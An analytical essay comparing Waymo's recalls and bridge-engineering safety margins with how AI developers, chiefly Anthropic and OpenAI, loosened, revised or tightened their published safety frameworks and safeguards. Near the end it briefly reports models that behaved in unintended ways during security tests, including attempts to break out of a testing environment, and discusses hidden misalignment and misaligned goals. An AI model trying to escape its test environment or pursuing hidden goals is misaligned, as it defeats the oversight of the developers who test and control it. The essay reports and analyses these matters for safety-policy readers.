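Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and at the end of the month Waymo's only remedy was still to keep its cars off freeways. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished fixing that fault on November 6.

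### Fast repairs and shared faults

Waymo has frequent small failures to learn from, whereas bridge engineers had few, and those were often fatal. Waymo's own monitoring detected the first school-bus incident, and 56 days later the company had updated every affected car. Nobody could have strengthened every cast-iron railway bridge in Britain that quickly after the Dee collapse. Waymo can respond even faster by restricting where its cars drive. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo drove into a flooded road in April 2026, and the company restricted the fleet's driving in similar conditions the same day.

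But fast measurement works only for common events. Suppose a new software release doubles the rate of some type of incident, and the fleet drives two million miles a week, as it did in October 2025. The table shows how many incidents to expect over eight weeks.

| Old rate | Expected with old software | Expected with new software |
|---|---|---|
| Once per million miles | 16 | 32 |
| Once per 10 million miles | 1.6 | 3.2 |
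| Once per 100 million miles | 0.16 | 0.32 |

Waymo would almost certainly notice the first change and probably miss the last. If the rarest events are also the deadliest, the company may replace a release before the release has driven enough miles to show whether it made those events more common. Koopman makes the related point about the school buses that most of Waymo's miles came from earlier software, so they could not establish that the current version was safe.

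Shared software also spreads faults from car to car. When one person misreads a closure sign, the next driver may well get it right, but five Waymos made the same kind of mistake in Phoenix on a single day, and seven did in the San Francisco area a month later. Claims Journal also described an NHTSA investigation of a Waymo that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, but nobody has linked that crash to the school-bus fault.

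### Where past success mattered

Waymo clearly reduced its safety margin when it removed safety drivers and extended service to freeways. The assertive driving style probably reduced it too, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much without measurements of the space and time the cars leave. The school-bus fault was different because Waymo lost a protection by accident.

Past success is a plausible reason for the expansion, since Waymo often cites its crash record. But Waymo compares its cars with a baseline over hundreds of millions of miles, which is much better evidence than NASA's two dozen shuttle flights. Growth explains the driving style better than past success does. Waymo reasoned from success most clearly in its answer to Austin, when it used a good overall record to defend keeping its cars on the road despite a specific fault it had not fixed.

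Waymo took most other warnings more seriously. It stopped freeway driving in May before anyone was hurt, much as NASA grounded shuttles over cracked fuel ducts. Returning to freeways in June was riskier, because the new software had little track record and the cars were already known to fail at closed lanes. The school-bus fault, by contrast, was new when it appeared in 2025.

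## The safety policies of AI developers

Waymo can usually count its cars' mistakes. Companies that build the most capable AI models also have to guard against harms that have never happened, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Many of these companies publish a safety framework, a policy that states which safeguards they will have at each level of AI capability.

A company can relax a safeguard already in use, or it can withdraw a promise about safeguards for future models. Withdrawing a promise doesn't immediately make anyone less safe, but it can matter later. Similarly, Theodore Cooper's higher stress limit for the Quebec Bridge was only a change on paper until builders put up the steel.

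### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 as a set of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help people make dangerous weapons, for example, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards ready. One set of safeguards, called ASL-3, includes security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and classifiers that block dangerous content. If the required safeguards could not be ready in time, Anthropic would pause development and deployment.

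The promise had an exception from the start, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," for example, if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection.

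That second version, of October 2024, also relaxed some rules already in force. Anthropic had promised to test its models every three months and to design the tests to leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. The buffer was a fairly literal safety margin. In a log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late and did not explicitly design the tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, extended the interval between tests to six months and dropped the fixed buffer.

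This looks a little like the normalization of deviance at NASA, but Anthropic also gave practical reasons. The three-month interval had led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and nobody could predict a model's abilities well enough to know how much safety a sixfold buffer provided. The first reason is sensible, but the second is less reassuring, because engineers who don't know where a limit lies usually want a larger margin. The new policy did require an argument that each model was far enough from the threshold, but it didn't specify how far that was.

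In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard's security requirements so that they no longer covered any sophisticated insiders. The earlier text had excluded only those working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that attackers were more likely to get past the filters than to steal the weights.

### Version 3.0

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the commitment to pause. It also turned several of its stricter promises into recommendations for the whole industry, including promises to protect model weights against theft by governments and to make a strong case, once AI could automate much of AI research, that the risks were under control. It kept the existing ASL-3 safeguards.

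Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's starting position also changed. Under the old policy, the company began with strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals had weaker ones. Under the new policy, it begins with weaker safeguards and will add more if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic (2026) blamed ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. The research organization RAND had described its own highest security standard as "currently not possible." Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds competition as a reason, because if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers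 with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened.

Anthropic said that it was finding it harder to show that its models were safe, which is almost the opposite of Petroski's argument. It did not give past success as a reason for the change, or argue that two and a half years without a catastrophe had shown its safeguards to be excessive. Competition and an unworkable rule explain the change much better than past success does.

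Williams and Freund disliked the update at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They later became more positive. They had never thought a pause likely, and preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. They also valued the addition of Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, and a public list of safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

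Some critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the old promise was binding. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Time he feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. His worry applies to any safety margin that people reduce in small steps, and one defense is a fixed threshold.

A safety commitment can also be useful before it takes effect. Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to build better classifiers because it needed them to meet ASL-3. The Roadmap is meant to create similar pressure with nonbinding goals, and there is some evidence that this can work. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its weapons filters, almost three months before its target date.

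### Thresholds that moved

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could still choose to pause. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, request outside reviews of Risk Reports. The next two versions, ending with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), changed important thresholds.

| Threshold | February 2026 | July 2026 |
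|---|---|---|
| New kinds of biological or chemical weapon: help from AI | Significantly helps capable teams | Can stand in for scarce, world-leading experts |
| New kinds of weapon: possible harm | Far worse than COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Automated AI research | A model could compress two years of progress into one | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI |

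The weapons threshold became harder to reach in one respect and easier in another. Anthropic explained only that the new wording better matched the threat it was concerned about. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's August Risk Report concluded that its models might significantly help the relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold. They might have met the old one, depending on how much harm such an attack could do. In that case, the policy would have required Anthropic to extend ASL-3-strength protections to more uses, but would not have required it to stop releasing models.

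Anthropic also decided that the research threshold would not apply if AI sped up research dramatically but overall progress stayed level or slowed for other reasons. A skeptic might suspect the company of changing the threshold to avoid crossing it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already passed the threshold, which serves as an early warning.

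Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met. According to a securities filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A company determined to avoid the threshold would hardly have declared it met before its current models had clearly reached it. On December 2, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the current policy.

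### OpenAI's framework and testing time

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical in several categories of risk. OpenAI would release a model only if its rating, with safeguards in place, was medium or lower.

The second version, of April 2025, removed persuasion from the categories. OpenAI had been testing its models for this ability, so the change relaxed an existing check. OpenAI's reason was that its usage rules could handle the problem better. The second version also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. This provision weakened a promise about the future because of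 competition, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite.

The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers days instead of months to run safety tests. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.

Both could be right, but some problems take time to find however fast the tests run. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. To show that the shorter period was as good as the longer one, OpenAI could have run the new tests on an old model and checked whether they found the same problems.

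In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of ignoring its own framework, which called for safeguards to keep a model with such abilities from acting against its developer's wishes. California law had begun to require developers to follow their published frameworks, so the accusation implied that OpenAI had also broken the law. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It judged that this model could not.

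OpenAI added other protections, including limits on who could use the most sensitive cybersecurity features, even though it had no proof that the model could carry out a serious attack on its own. The dispute was therefore about a safeguard that OpenAI had promised, or seemed to have promised, but had not put in place. In its defense, OpenAI argued about how to read the rule and did not cite the good behavior of earlier models.

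### ChatGPT's mental-health restrictions

In October 2025, OpenAI came closer to citing results as a reason to relax restrictions. It had added protections to ChatGPT that autumn, including parental controls, after the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued the company. On October 14, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. He said the company would "safely relax the restrictions in most cases" now that it had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had new tools.

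This was a plan to relax existing safeguards because things had improved. Altman partly took it back the next day, writing that OpenAI was not loosening any policies related to mental health and wanted to give adults more freedom. He may have meant that the company would lift restrictions only for people who were not at risk.

This reasoning is weak because the restrictions may have caused any drop in harm while they were in force, which would be a reason to keep them. Suspension bridge designers made the same mistake when they saw that stiff decks stayed steady in wind and concluded that decks didn't need to be stiff.

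But OpenAI also had evidence that didn't depend on the restrictions. On October 27 it published tests of an updated model on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model responded as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version, which cut unwanted responses by about three-fifths. This supports relaxing some restrictions much better than a few weeks without incidents would. However, OpenAI designed the tests itself and published the figures two weeks after Altman's announcement. It also estimated that 0.15% of users had conversations in a given week that showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With around 800 million weekly users, that is more than a million people, so even a small error rate could affect many of them.

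### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's most serious known loss of a safeguard was accidental. From May 2025 to April 2026, its classifiers for biological-weapons content did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web, drawing on Anthropic's August Risk Report, says roughly 50,000 people had access and about 133 million exchanges took place. Outside vendors vetted these contractors, and many had no screening that could stop even the lowest category of attacker Anthropic plans for.

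A software setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody received any sign that the filters were not working. Rasmussen had warned about this kind of unnoticed loss of protection. Waymo's monitoring, by contrast, caught the first known case of its school-bus fault.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to misuse the models. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen conversations from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, but the review couldn't catch any misuse that Sonnet 5 had failed to flag.

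While the filters were off, Anthropic rewrote its policy and promised to keep its existing safeguards. Its first Risk Report, that February, rated the risk from its models as very low without considering the contractor platforms. Anthropic has since raised that rating to low and concluded that similar undiscovered gaps were more likely than it had thought. That is a better response to a near miss than Marshall's managers gave to the eroded O-rings, because Anthropic did not treat the lack of harm as proof that the remaining defenses were enough.

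The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad as those the company disclosed, but would not have expected it to disclose them all. A developer that publishes less may look safer without being safer.

### Releasing in steps

Developers have a good argument for changing safeguards as they learn. OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, and argued in 2023 that no laboratory can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model. A company that releases models in small steps can find problems while they are still minor. It can also withdraw a model or tighten a filter within hours, whereas the engineers at West Gate could not easily take down a span already 165 feet in the air. Safeguards that are too broad also do harm, for instance when they block help for medical researchers.

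Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is the best example. The company released the model with a very broad biology filter, then spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules to let harmless uses through, with advice from internal and outside experts. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Anthropic did relax a safeguard already in force, but it did so because it had studied which parts of the filter were unnecessary. AISC likewise relied on beam tests when it raised its permitted stresses in 1961.

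Learning from use has also led to stricter safeguards:

- After its models behaved in unintended ways during security tests, Anthropic paused the tests and built a classifier that blocks attempts to break out of a testing environment, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes.
- It extended its cybersecurity safeguards to research on breaking widely used encryption, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*.
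- In August it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from very low to low. It thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating, but the incidents had made it less certain.

The argument for releasing in small steps assumes that a company will notice problems and can recover from them. On the contractor platforms, the problem went unnoticed for eleven months, and nobody could undo a biological attack by updating a filter the next day. Releasing in steps is therefore a much better way to adjust rules about embarrassing or mildly harmful answers than to find out how much protection against weapons is enough.

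### How much of a good record carries over

Each new model also differs from the last, so the old model's record applies to it only in part. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model handles *n* conversations without a serious incident. Its true rate of such incidents is then probably below 3/*n*. Now suppose that people use a share *q* of conversations with its successor for things the old model could not do, and that serious incidents happen in those at a rate *r*. The successor's overall rate could be as high as

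(1 − *q*)(3/*n*) + *qr*

If an old model has had no serious incidents in 100 million conversations, its rate is probably at most 3 per 100 million. Suppose only 1% of its successor's conversations involve new uses, and one in 100,000 of those leads to a serious incident. The successor could then have about 13 incidents per 100 million conversations. Most of that risk comes from the new uses, which the old record doesn't cover. The formula also assumes that the successor handles the old tasks as safely as the old model did.

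Some of the record from earlier models does carry over to new ones, because successive models often share training methods and safeguards. A new model may also behave better than its predecessor. The latest Claude models, for example, seem better at resisting hidden instructions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with earlier models as one of four arguments that its current ones are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. The other three rest on how Anthropic trained the models and on direct tests of them. The report lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. The bridge engineers who extended familiar designs had the same problem but rarely wrote it down.

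Testing each new model would reduce the need to rely on evidence from its predecessors, but good tests are slow. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial of how much its models could help people with biological work, and found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Its models also already score so well on its clearest tests of AI research ability that those tests no longer measure improvement.

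More time between models would help with the slow tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive argues that developers need to slow down (Amodei, 2026). He still opposes a general halt to AI development, partly because authoritarian governments might then get ahead. The essay also disclosed a delay in training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. The pause came nine months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and its public policy doesn't specify how long the pause must last.
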